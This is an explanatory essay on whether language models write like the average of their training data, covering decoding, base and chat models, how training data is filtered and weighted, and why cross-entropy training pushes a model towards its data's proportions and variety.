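# Do Language Models Write Like the Average of Their Training Data?

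## What does it mean to say that a language model writes like the average person?

A large language model is a neural network, a very large adjustable mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Developers adjust the function using an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on the result. Because these models learn from what people have written, many people expect them to write like the average person. Whether they do depends on the kind of model and on what "average" means, and people use the word here in at least four senses.

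### How a model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program samples from these probabilities, which means it picks a word at random but picks "all" about 44 times in 100. The program then adds the chosen word to the phrase and runs the model again. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance that the continuation starts "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole paragraph is calculated the same way, by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it.

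Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Most common English words are single tokens, so thinking of tokens as words is a reasonable simplification.

Sampling in proportion to the probabilities is only one way to choose a token. *Large Language Models*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, describes several others. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling only from the most probable tokens that together hold some share of the probability, such as 90%. The program can also adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. It divides the model's internal score for each token by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities, which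 has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already likely, and higher ones flatten the differences.

### Base models and chat models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they have it predict the next token across a vast amount of text from web pages, books and other sources, and after each prediction they adjust it to make the token that actually came next more likely. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and continued with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is useless as an answer, but a page of exercises could reasonably continue that way.

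Developers then post-train the model to make it more helpful. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to predict, token by token, good responses to a large set of instructions. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to make responses like the preferred ones more probable. Developers also train recent models by having them solve problems, for instance in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The result is a chat model, the kind people talk to.

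The distinction between base and chat models matters because most people's impression of "AI writing" comes from chat models, but the main reason for expecting a model to write like its training data applies to base models. In preference training, raters judge which of two answers is better, regardless of how often people write such answers. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, note that tuning a model to follow instructions also alters its linguistic profile. They add that the training data of recent base models may include the output of other language models, so they treat davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a relatively clean case.

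### The claim that models "regress to the mean"

Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, which volunteer editors maintain to help each other spot chatbot text, contains a well-known statement of the popular view. The editors write that models use statistics to guess what should come next, so their output "tends to regress to the mean", meaning that it tends towards "the most statistically likely result that applies to the widest variety of cases". Preference training then pushes the prose further towards what most people find palatable. In the editors' example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry".

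James Folta repeated the idea in Literary Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing*, where he attributed the servile positivity of many models to a trend towards a mean. Ted Chiang had already argued something similar in 2024, in The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*. A short prompt for a long story leaves thousands of choices open, and he wrote that one way for a program to fill them in is to "take an average of the choices that other writers have made", which makes the story bland. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) describes the models' architecture itself as "designed to reduce variance and converge on the statistical mean", although it mainly argues that the resulting uniformity can help people recombine knowledge across fields.

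These writers have noticed something about chatbot prose, but they explain it by confusing ideas that statisticians keep separate. The most likely result is the mode of a distribution, which can be far from its mean. Regression to the mean is different from both. Francis Galton, who described it in the nineteenth century, found that the children of unusually tall parents were on average only about two thirds as far from the population's average height as their parents were. The children's heights still varied as much as the parents' did, because parents of ordinary height also had some unusually tall and unusually short children. So regression to the mean in its proper sense gives no reason to expect uniform text.

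The "titan of industry" example raises another problem for the theory. The editors observe that such descriptions become less specific and more exaggerated at the same time. A move towards an average could perhaps explain the loss of the train coupling, but the exaggeration is harder to explain this way, since encyclopedia prose is not so exaggerated on average. The editors answer that text on the internet mostly flatters famous people, which may well be true. But then the average is that of the internet, not of encyclopedias, and a model that reproduced each kind of writing in its usual context would produce the sober version.

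### Four meanings of "average"

Suppose 60% of letter writers open with "Dear", 30% with "Hi" and 10% with "Hello there", and a model has learned these proportions exactly. How should we expect its letters to open?

A faithful sampler uses each opening as often as people do. Over a thousand letters, it opens about 600 with "Dear", 300 with "Hi" and 100 with "Hello there". Its output is average only in the sense that its letters as a group resemble everyone's letters as a group, and any one of its letters may be quite unusual.

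A mode-seeker always produces the most common text, so its proportions are 100/0/0. The phrase "the most statistically likely result" describes this behavior, which people understandably expect from a machine built for prediction. If the task were to guess how the next letter opens, answering "Dear" every time would be right 60% of the time, while a faithful sampler would be right only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). But a mode-seeker imitates the letters poorly, because it never produces the other two openings. Even Jurafsky and Martin, a few pages after carefully explaining sampling, describe a model as responding with the most likely word given the prompt. That is true with greedy decoding, and a low temperature shifts the output in that direction. If we treat each opening as a single token, a temperature of 0.5 turns 60/30/10 into roughly 78/20/2. Mode-seeking can therefore come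 from a decoding setting, without any change to what the model has learned.

Even "the most common text" is easy to misidentify. Suppose 60% of letters open with "Dear" and split evenly among three continuations, so each version makes up 20% of all letters. Another 30% open with "Hi" and all continue in the same way. The most common whole letter then begins with "Hi", but a program that takes the most probable word at each step starts with "Dear" and misses it.

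An arithmetic average requires numbers. Researchers can't average "Dear" and "Hi", but they can count the words in a sentence or the verbs in the past tense, and check whether a model's mean matches the human one. If half of all writers used 10-word sentences and the other half used 30-word sentences, the mean would be 20, a length that nobody writes. A model that mixed 10s and 30s in the same proportions as people would match this mean, but so would a model that mixed 5s and 35s equally, so matching the mean is a rather weak test. A mode-seeking model, which always picks the most common option, can fail even this test. If 51% of writers used the shorter sentence, the model would write 10 words every time, while the human mean would be 19.8.

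The remaining sense is the midpoint of all styles, where every sentence has 20 words. Much of the talk about models as blenders seems to assume this sense. Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel "average"*, a blog post defending Chiang's phrase, describes language models as averaging machines and starts from the mathematical space in which each word is a point. Points in a space can be averaged, and networks do a lot of this sort of arithmetic internally, but their output is a list of probabilities, from which the program picks one token. When the context leaves the choice between "Dear" and "Hi" open, the model might put 0.6 on one and 0.3 on the other, and no token lies halfway between them. Sentence lengths do have a midpoint, so a model could write 20-word sentences, but only by giving high probability to something that none of the writers did.

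Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, offer a better picture of a base model, as a mixture of speakers. They write the probability of an utterance u in a context c as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z stands for a speaker with particular emotions, beliefs and goals. One can read the formula as a recipe in two steps: pick a speaker who might plausibly be talking in this context, then pick something this speaker would say. There is averaging here, but it is averaging of probabilities and not of texts. In the sentence-length example the recipe picks either a short-sentence writer or a long-sentence writer, and yields 10 words or 30.

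The context also changes which speakers are plausible. Suppose half of all letters are business letters, 90% of which open with "Dear", and the other half are letters to friends, 30% of which do. Overall, 60% of letters still open with "Dear", but a faithful sampler should open with it 90% of the time when the prompt includes an unpaid invoice. According to Kang and colleagues, chat models fit this picture less well because post-training is meant to produce one consistent "voice", more or less regardless of who might be speaking.

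### Location and spread

Most of the evidence on whether models write like people is about either location (whether a model's output has the same centre as human writing) or spread (whether it varies as much). For sentence length, the mean measures location, and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, measures spread. The table gives both for the imaginary writers above and for two more.

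| Writer | Sentence lengths | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | half 10 words, half 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Faithful sampler | half 10, half 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Mode-seeker, if 10 is slightly commoner | all 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A model that matches only the mean | half 5, half 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Midpoint writer | all 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Uniform and off-centre | all 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Varied and off-centre | half 20, half 50 | 35 | 15 |

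A model's writing can differ from people's in its average or in how much it varies, and either can happen without the other. If a model's sentences are all alike but longer than any that people write, a reader could easily mistake their sameness for averageness.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) measured both location and spread for seven chat models across five registers, which are varieties of language suited to particular situations, such as conversation or news. The models tended to use longer words than people in every register, which is a difference in location. Their texts also tended to vary less than human texts in four registers, but varied more in conversation. The team sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation, so the sampling settings cannot explain the reduced variation.

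Casual users can't easily notice a loss of diversity, because it shows only across many answers, while the gain in quality is visible in each one. A letter that opens with "Dear" looks the same whether it came from a faithful sampler or a mode-seeker, and a reader would have to compare many letters to tell which it was. The essayist Gwern makes this point in *mode collapse*, a page named after the usual term for output that is less varied than the population it is compared with.

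Answering either question also requires choosing a group of people to compare the model with. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), one critic warns of a "LinkedIn average", the bland corporate prose that people post on that networking site. This may be a fair description of some chatbot text, but the average LinkedIn post is not much like the average text message or the average novel. For a base model, the comparison group is the people who wrote its training text, weighted by how much of each person's writing the developers collected. Even a perfectly faithful sampler of that text would write like people in general only to the extent that the text represents how they write.

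## Whose writing is in the training data?

Language models learn from a narrow selection of human language. People write down only a small and unusual part of what they say and do. Developers then throw away most of the writing they collect and train on some of the rest more than once. The companies behind the best-known chatbots publish little about this process, so the best evidence comes from open models such as Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 along with its training data.

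### What people write down

Most language is spoken and never recorded. If the average person speaks 5,000 words a day, the world's eight billion people say about 40 trillion words daily, nearly seven times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer argue in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that models have very little access to unscripted conversation. They consider film and television scripts a poor substitute because real people are not funny or hurtful in the way sitcom characters are. They also worry that writing preserves some moods more than others. For example, an online quarrel can stay on the web for years even if the two people later make up in an unrecorded conversation.

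Schneier and Palmer compare this to historians relying on lopsided records. Cicero wrote 10% of all surviving Latin, and his works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic", so the Romans as a whole can seem more devoted to their republic than they may have been.

They are right that ordinary talk is missing from the training data, but their evidence for its effect on models is weaker. In one of their examples, ChatGPT responds to "I hate Beth!" by validating the feeling, offering to listen and asking what is going on, at greater length than a friend would. But ChatGPT has been post-trained, which could produce this sort of reply however much conversation was in the base model's training data.

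Web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, also miss most private writing, such as emails and text messages. Even the public writing they reach gives a skewed picture of people's lives. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), called this reporting bias and looked for it in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 and "hugged" 610,000. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

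Their explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that speakers try to be as informative as necessary and no more. People mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two, because listeners already assume he does. People also prefer to write about things that others will find interesting, which helps explain why they write about murders so often.

A model that reproduces its training text faithfully should therefore write about murder more than about breathing, as people do. It does not necessarily learn a false picture of the world. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that early models such as GPT-2 had learned many facts that people rarely state, but exaggerated rare events like dying even more than the text did. Larger models seem to do better. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos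 and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. In the Wikipedia sentences that Shwartz and Choi collected, writers described bananas as green more often than any other colour. A good model could have learned that bananas are usually yellow and still write "green banana" as often as people do.

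### From the web to the training mix

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the model's developers built its pretraining data, Dolma 3. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents collected up to the end of 2024, by which time chatbots had written some web pages. They removed spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and every document without English, which left 38.8 billion documents.

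Next they removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of what remained, and near-copies made up 23% of the rest. This left 9.7 billion web documents. Removing duplicates changes how much each text counts. If a thousand websites carry the same press release, a reader browsing the web is much more likely to see it than a blog post that appears once, but after deduplication the two count equally.

The developers then brought some repetition back for pages they considered good. They rated pages with a simple classifier trained to tell "high-quality" text from ordinary web text. Its examples of high quality came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and from collections of chatbot instructions and conversations. A page therefore scores well when its wording resembles a chatbot's answer or a patient explanation on Reddit. Within each of 24 topics, the developers dropped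 the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In their example, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. If the pages in between appeared once and all pages were equally long, the top 5% would make up 39% of the topic's text.

The developers also had to decide how much of each topic to include. They wanted the mix that would produce the best scores on tasks such as mathematics, coding and answering questions, not one that matched how often people write about each subject. They trained many small models on different mixes, tested them, and used the results to predict which mix would work best. The mix they chose had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. It worked well for their purposes. In a larger trial, a model trained on the new mix did worse on only 13 of 54 tasks.

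The table compares the text that the developers had after filtering and deduplication with the mix that they trained on, measured in tokens.

| Source | Share of available text | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Computer code from GitHub | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with their original notation | 0.2% | 0.9% |
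| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

About one in 80 of the crawled documents contributed text to the training mix, although many of the others were copies. Code's share of the mix is more than four times its share of the available text. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply about one token in 2,400.

Weighting by topic and weighting by quality should affect a model's writing differently. Doubling the weight of every page about software makes the model more likely to write about software, but doesn't change how those pages are written. Once a prompt has set the topic, that weight hardly matters. Choosing pages by their wording within each topic matters more, because it changes which examples of, say, gardening advice the model learns from, and so should change how the model writes such advice.

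### Whose pages the filters keep

Quality filters measure quality indirectly, partly through style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles. For about 7% of them, the change led the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, to accept text it would otherwise have excluded.

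Dolma 3's classifier follows the design of an earlier classifier, DCLM, which gives exam questions high scores. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on an English-French model, describes a test in which the developers mixed questions from two standard AI tests into a large body of web text. The DCLM classifier ranked all of the questions in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only that top 5%, such questions become about 20 times as common in the training data as they were on the web.

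These preferences also affect who gets into the data. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, and ran ten common filters on a page from each. One filter gives higher scores to pages that resemble those Reddit users link to. Keeping only the 10% of pages it scored highest would keep 43% of those by game developers. Removing only the 10% it scored lowest would remove 31% of those by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to get lower scores, but this effect was small. Lucy and colleagues cite an earlier study of high school newspapers, in which a copy of GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to papers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

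Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters preferred individuals to organisations, even when both wrote about the same topic. They had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's wealth and how its pages scored, so the filters do not simply favour the powerful. However, about three quarters of the websites belonged to organisations in the first place, so the typical site in the collection is a business or institution presenting itself to the public.

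Language is a much bigger barrier. The Olmo 3 developers kept only English documents, which leaves out most of the world's people except when they write in English. Even then, language filters remove some of their pages. Lucy and colleagues found that one filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, although every page in the study had already passed a test for English. Some of the pages mixed languages, and the filters sometimes misclassified the names of products, people or places as foreign text.

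Other developers do train on many languages, but they often can't tell where their text comes from. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used clues in web addresses to look for the region of 30.9 billion documents from two large open collections, and could assign one to only about a quarter. Even among their high-confidence labels, only 41% matched the region declared on the page. Knowing a document's language doesn't solve this problem, because a page in Spanish or English could come from any of dozens of countries.

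The best-studied case of under-representation within English is African American Language, which many Black Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to look for it in 12 open collections of training text. It made up 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered collection, 0.007% in another, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Native speakers checked a sample of the texts the classifier had identified and found no identifiable features of the variety in more than half of them, so the true figures may well be lower, unless the classifier also missed many texts. Of the 16 filters the researchers tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English.

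Much of what remains is also a poor guide to how people talk, so even a model that learned it perfectly would learn a somewhat distorted version of the variety. In one filtered collection, the native speakers judged that 51% of the texts with features of the variety were unlikely to come from someone who speaks it. Some were marketing posts by companies that borrowed the style. About 12% of the documents the classifier had picked out overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics.

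Better filters wouldn't fix this on their own. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or lyrics in the same language variety, but few such transcripts are available online. This supports Schneier and Palmer's point about the lack of spoken conversation in training data, and it suggests that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

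### Assistant-style text in base models

After training Olmo 3 on Dolma 3, the developers ran a second stage of pretraining, called midtraining, on another 100 billion tokens chosen mainly to improve the model's mathematics, coding and question answering. The sources they label as synthetic add up to about 58% of this mix, while pages from the general web crawl make up only 22%. For example, the developers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions for one source, and had Qwen3 rewrite web pages about mathematics for another. About 6% of the mix is instructions with responses, and another 8% is worked reasoning, some of it from other companies' models.

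Midtraining uses less than 2% as many tokens as the first stage, but it comes late, and the developers note that text in the form of tasks has an outsized effect on test results. They included the instructions and reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The model is still a base model in the sense that it has only learned to predict text, but some of that text came from assistants.

Developers who keep their data secret may do the same, and a model's output can offer clues. Given an empty prompt, a base model has no context, so its output should reflect its training data as a whole. In tests from 2024, the most likely output of Meta's base model Llama 3 8B was a multiple-choice arithmetic exercise with its answer. Microsoft's Phi-3, which was trained on a lot of synthetic text, produced a programming question and a chatbot-style reply. An early version of Olmo, whose developers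 had openly used instruction data late in training, also produced a programming question. Mistral's base model instead began a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma, which is the kind of text one would expect from the web.

These results suggest that some base models had already been trained on plenty of exercises and assistant-style answers, but they don't show how much. The test can miss such data. For example, the model JetMoE produced ordinary computer code, even though its developers also described a special late stage of training. The test can also exaggerate the amount, because it looks for the single most likely output. That output can come from thousands of exercises built on one template rather than from millions of varied web pages, just as it came from the identical "Hi" letters rather than the more common but more varied "Dear" letters. Drawing many random samples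 would give a better estimate of the proportions.

### A model of some variety of English

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that language models are models of varieties of language, and that researchers have neglected the basic question of what these models represent. Linguists use "variety" for a population of texts that have something in common outside the text: who produced them (dialect), in what situation (register), or when (period). Present-day conversation in Canadian French is one variety, and twentieth-century novels by Scottish women are another. Any collection of texts is a sample of some variety, although it may be a bad sample. In the paper's example, a handful of emails and transcribed conversations from Great Britain represent British English, "just not very well". A model therefore always represents some particular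 variety, even if its developers didn't choose it or couldn't describe it.

By this definition, Dolma 3 is a sample of public English documents up to 2024, with extra weight on science, software, and pages that read like good explanations. Grieve and colleagues would prefer developers to decide which variety of language they want to model, identify the smaller varieties within it, and sample from each, instead of taking whatever is easy to collect.

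Collecting a representative sample would be difficult at the scale of trillions of tokens, especially for speech, and many developers would reasonably reply that they don't want one. Someone who needs help with a proof is better off with a model trained on a disproportionate amount of mathematics. Representing a group fairly in the data also doesn't settle how a chatbot should write. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream white English, though such users may well want to be understood when they write in their own variety.

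Whether a model writes like people in general depends heavily on whose writing is in its training data. A model could match that data in every respect and still not write or talk like the average person. If it reproduced the Dolma 3 mix perfectly, it would devote about 7% of its output to code and nearly 14% to academic PDFs, which hardly anyone does. A prompt could steer it towards a chat between friends, but it would have to base that chat on forum threads, interviews and other dialogue that people have put online.

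## Why should a well-trained model reproduce its training distribution?

Developers score a model's predictions during pretraining in a way that pushes its probabilities towards the proportions in the training text, whatever mix of text they choose. A short mathematical argument shows this for any kind of network, but only under certain conditions, and chatbots don't meet all of them.

### How pretraining scores a prediction

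The penalty for each prediction during pretraining is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, which researchers call the cross-entropy and measure in nats.

Take the letter writers again, 60% of whom open with "Dear", 30% with "Hi" and 10% with "Hello there". If p(x) is the share of letters with opening x, and q(x) is the model's probability for it, then

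cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

A model with exactly the right probabilities has a cross-entropy of about 0.90 nats. Suppose another model exaggerates the most common choice, giving "Dear" a probability of 0.9, "Hi" 0.08 and "Hello there" 0.02. Its loss is only 0.11 when a letter opens with "Dear", but 2.53 for each "Hi" and 3.91 for each "Hello there", so its average loss, or cross-entropy, rises to 1.21. A model that flattens the probabilities to one third each also does worse, with a cross-entropy of 1.10. A model that puts all its probability on "Dear" has an infinite loss the first time a letter opens with "Hi".

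No other set of probabilities does better than the true ones. To see why, split the cross-entropy into two parts:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The first part is the entropy of the data, 0.90 nats here, and nothing about the model can change it. The second part is the KL divergence from the data to the model, which is 0.31 for the overconfident model. It can never be negative. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only when t is 1. Putting t = q(x)/p(x) gives

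Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1] = Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) = 0

The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence, so the KL divergence is at least zero. It is zero only if q(x) equals p(x) for every opening.

Developers score a model on the probability it gives to the word that actually comes next, and always guessing "Dear" is the worst strategy under that scoring. It would be the best strategy if they scored how often the model's top guess was right.

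The same reasoning applies to whole texts. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the token penalties add up to the text's penalty. Predicting the next token and modelling whole documents are therefore mathematically the same task, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They add that this ignores the computation involved, since a book can be printed one word at a time but usually takes many drafts to write.

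Training never reaches the minimum exactly, but it should at least remove simple errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show this by rescaling the probabilities that a model has set too high. Suppose we multiply the overconfident model's 0.9 for "Dear" by a factor s and then rescale all three probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the cross-entropy changes with s at a rate of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is the model's excess probability for "Dear". As long as there is an excess, shrinking it lowers the cross-entropy. The best value of s is one sixth, which gives 60%, 32% and 8% and removes about 99% of the KL divergence.

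Nobody knows the entropy of real text, the equivalent of the 0.90. Developers can measure a model's cross-entropy, the equivalent of the 1.21, so they can tell which of two models is closer to the data, but not how far either is from matching it.

### From matching probabilities to matching variety

A low KL divergence also limits how much a model's variety can differ from people's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are the same. For a single choice, such as how to open a letter, this is the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. Two letters by different people open the same way with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, compared with 0.82 for two letters by the overconfident model. One divided by the collision probability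 gives the effective number of choices, which is about 2.2 for the people and 1.2 for the model.

Their theorem puts a ceiling on the gap between the two collision probabilities:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

In the example, the gap is 0.36 and the ceiling is √0.31, or 0.56. The proof treats a collision as a property of a pair of responses. The probability of a collision can't differ between two distributions over pairs by more than their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes (0.45 here). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions over pairs. That divergence is twice the one for single responses, so the ceiling is the square root of the KL divergence for single responses.

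The theorem also holds if we score how similar two responses are instead of checking whether they are identical, as long as the score runs from 0 to 1. This matters for long answers, which are almost never identical. A low KL divergence controls averages as well as variety. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, use a similar inequality for the average of any bounded property of a text, such as whether a letter opens with "Dear" or contains a particular word.

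The ceiling is of little use for long texts. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, so an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat after 100 tokens. The ceiling is then 1, which rules out nothing, and small errors can in fact build up as a text gets longer.

### Why imperfect models can err in either direction

The theorem limits the size of the gap but not its direction. To explain the direction, Skobelev and colleagues imagine training many models on different samples of the same data. The expected gap in collision probability is then the sum of three terms:

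- The variance, which is how much the models' probabilities differ from one another.
- The squared bias, where the bias b(x) is the models' average probability for x minus the true one, and one adds up b(x)² over all options.
- The alignment, 2Σ p(x) b(x), which is positive when the models lean towards options that are already common and negative when they lean towards rare ones.

Variance and squared bias can't be negative, so they can only increase repetition. Only the alignment term can reduce it. The table shows this calculation for three imaginary ways of modelling the letters.

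| Model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Gap in collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the proportions in ten random letters | 0.054 | 0 | 0 | +0.054 |
| Always 40/30/30 | 0 | 0.080 | −0.200 | −0.120 |
| Always 90/8/2 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.212 | +0.357 |

The model that copies ten letters is the least obvious case. Its proportions are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many samples, but the errors don't cancel out in the collision probability. A sample with seven "Dears", three "Hi"s and no "Hello there" gives 0.58, which is too repetitive. The opposite error, with five, three and two, gives 0.38, which is too varied. The average of the two is 0.48, still above the true 0.46. With a thousand letters, the expected gap would shrink to about 0.0005.

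### Tests with known targets

Skobelev and colleagues tested these ideas on two artificial languages whose exact probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 10,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 data sizes. For the first language, the models started from random settings. They were too varied with the least data and too repetitive at most larger sizes. For the second, the researchers first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens. After 500 sequences of the language, these models' collision probability averaged about 4.5 times the true value. Most of the excess came from variance and squared bias, not from the favoured tokens. The alignment term was positive only at intermediate data sizes, and even there it explained at most 31% of the excess.

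They also compared the actual errors with a tighter version of their ceiling in 150,000 contexts. They had proved that errors couldn't exceed the ceiling, so the comparison is mainly useful for showing how loose it was. The typical error was 14% of the maximum allowed, although one reached 98%.

The other two experiments used people's answers. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning, which has the same objective as pretraining, to four small chat models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. One dataset came from three opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a multiple-choice question. The researchers compared the model's probabilities with the answers of at least 60 people in that group. They report the model's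 collision probability divided by the human one, so 1 is a perfect match and 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do.

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey, and after fine-tuning on all the data, the medians were between 0.99 and 1.02. The medians were slightly higher, from 1.03 to 1.08, when the researchers compared the models with people whose answers they had kept out of both training and validation.

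In the last experiment, the models wrote Python programs for contest problems. The researchers compared the programs' structure with that of accepted human solutions from a collection called CodeNet. The table shows each model's median ratio on CodeNet and on the General Social Survey.

| Model | Survey, before | Survey, highest during fine-tuning | Survey, all data | CodeNet, before | CodeNet, all data |
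|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Both Qwen models started out more varied than people at programming, and fine-tuning reduced that variety. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also make a model's variety less human. Qwen3.5 2B's survey answers had the right amount of variety before fine-tuning, became far too repetitive after a little of it, and recovered only with more data.

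The survey result is stronger than the programming result because the researchers also measured the total variation distance between the models' answers and people's. Its median fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. A correct collision probability alone doesn't show that a model has the right distribution, since a model that swapped the shares of "Dear" and "Hi" would have the same collision probability. The programming result is weaker because the researchers could only compare programs that were valid Python, and only 13.5% of Qwen3.5 4B's programs were valid before fine-tuning. Differences in default settings also make the models hard to compare with one another.

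These experiments show that low variety isn't built into language models, since more training on the same objective removed it, but they don't show that pretraining on trillions of tokens has the same effect on open-ended prose. Picking one of a few lettered options is much easier to learn than writing such prose, and the researchers tested the models on the same questions they had used in training.

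### Two meanings of calibration

A model has distributional calibration if it produces each kind of text as often as the target population does. For example, if the people it learned from open 60% of their letters with "Dear", the model does too. Researchers more often use "calibration" to mean that a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this meaning with the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

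In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues apply this idea to questions with free-form answers. They sample 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They take the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, the largest group's answer is correct on 70% of the questions where the model's confidence is 70%.

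A model that perfectly matched the answers in a collection of questions would also be calibrated on it, as long as we count those answers as correct. Calibrated confidence is the weaker property, because a model can have it without matching the answers. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, if 90% of business letters and 30% of letters to friends open with "Dear", and the two kinds are equally common, a model that gave "Dear" a probability of 0.6 in every letter would be right on average but wrong for each kind.

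A model can also match its training data and give wrong answers, because people are sometimes wrong. If 80% of those who write about a question repeat a popular mistake, the model will repeat it 80% of the time. On a quiz, it would be confident and mistaken.

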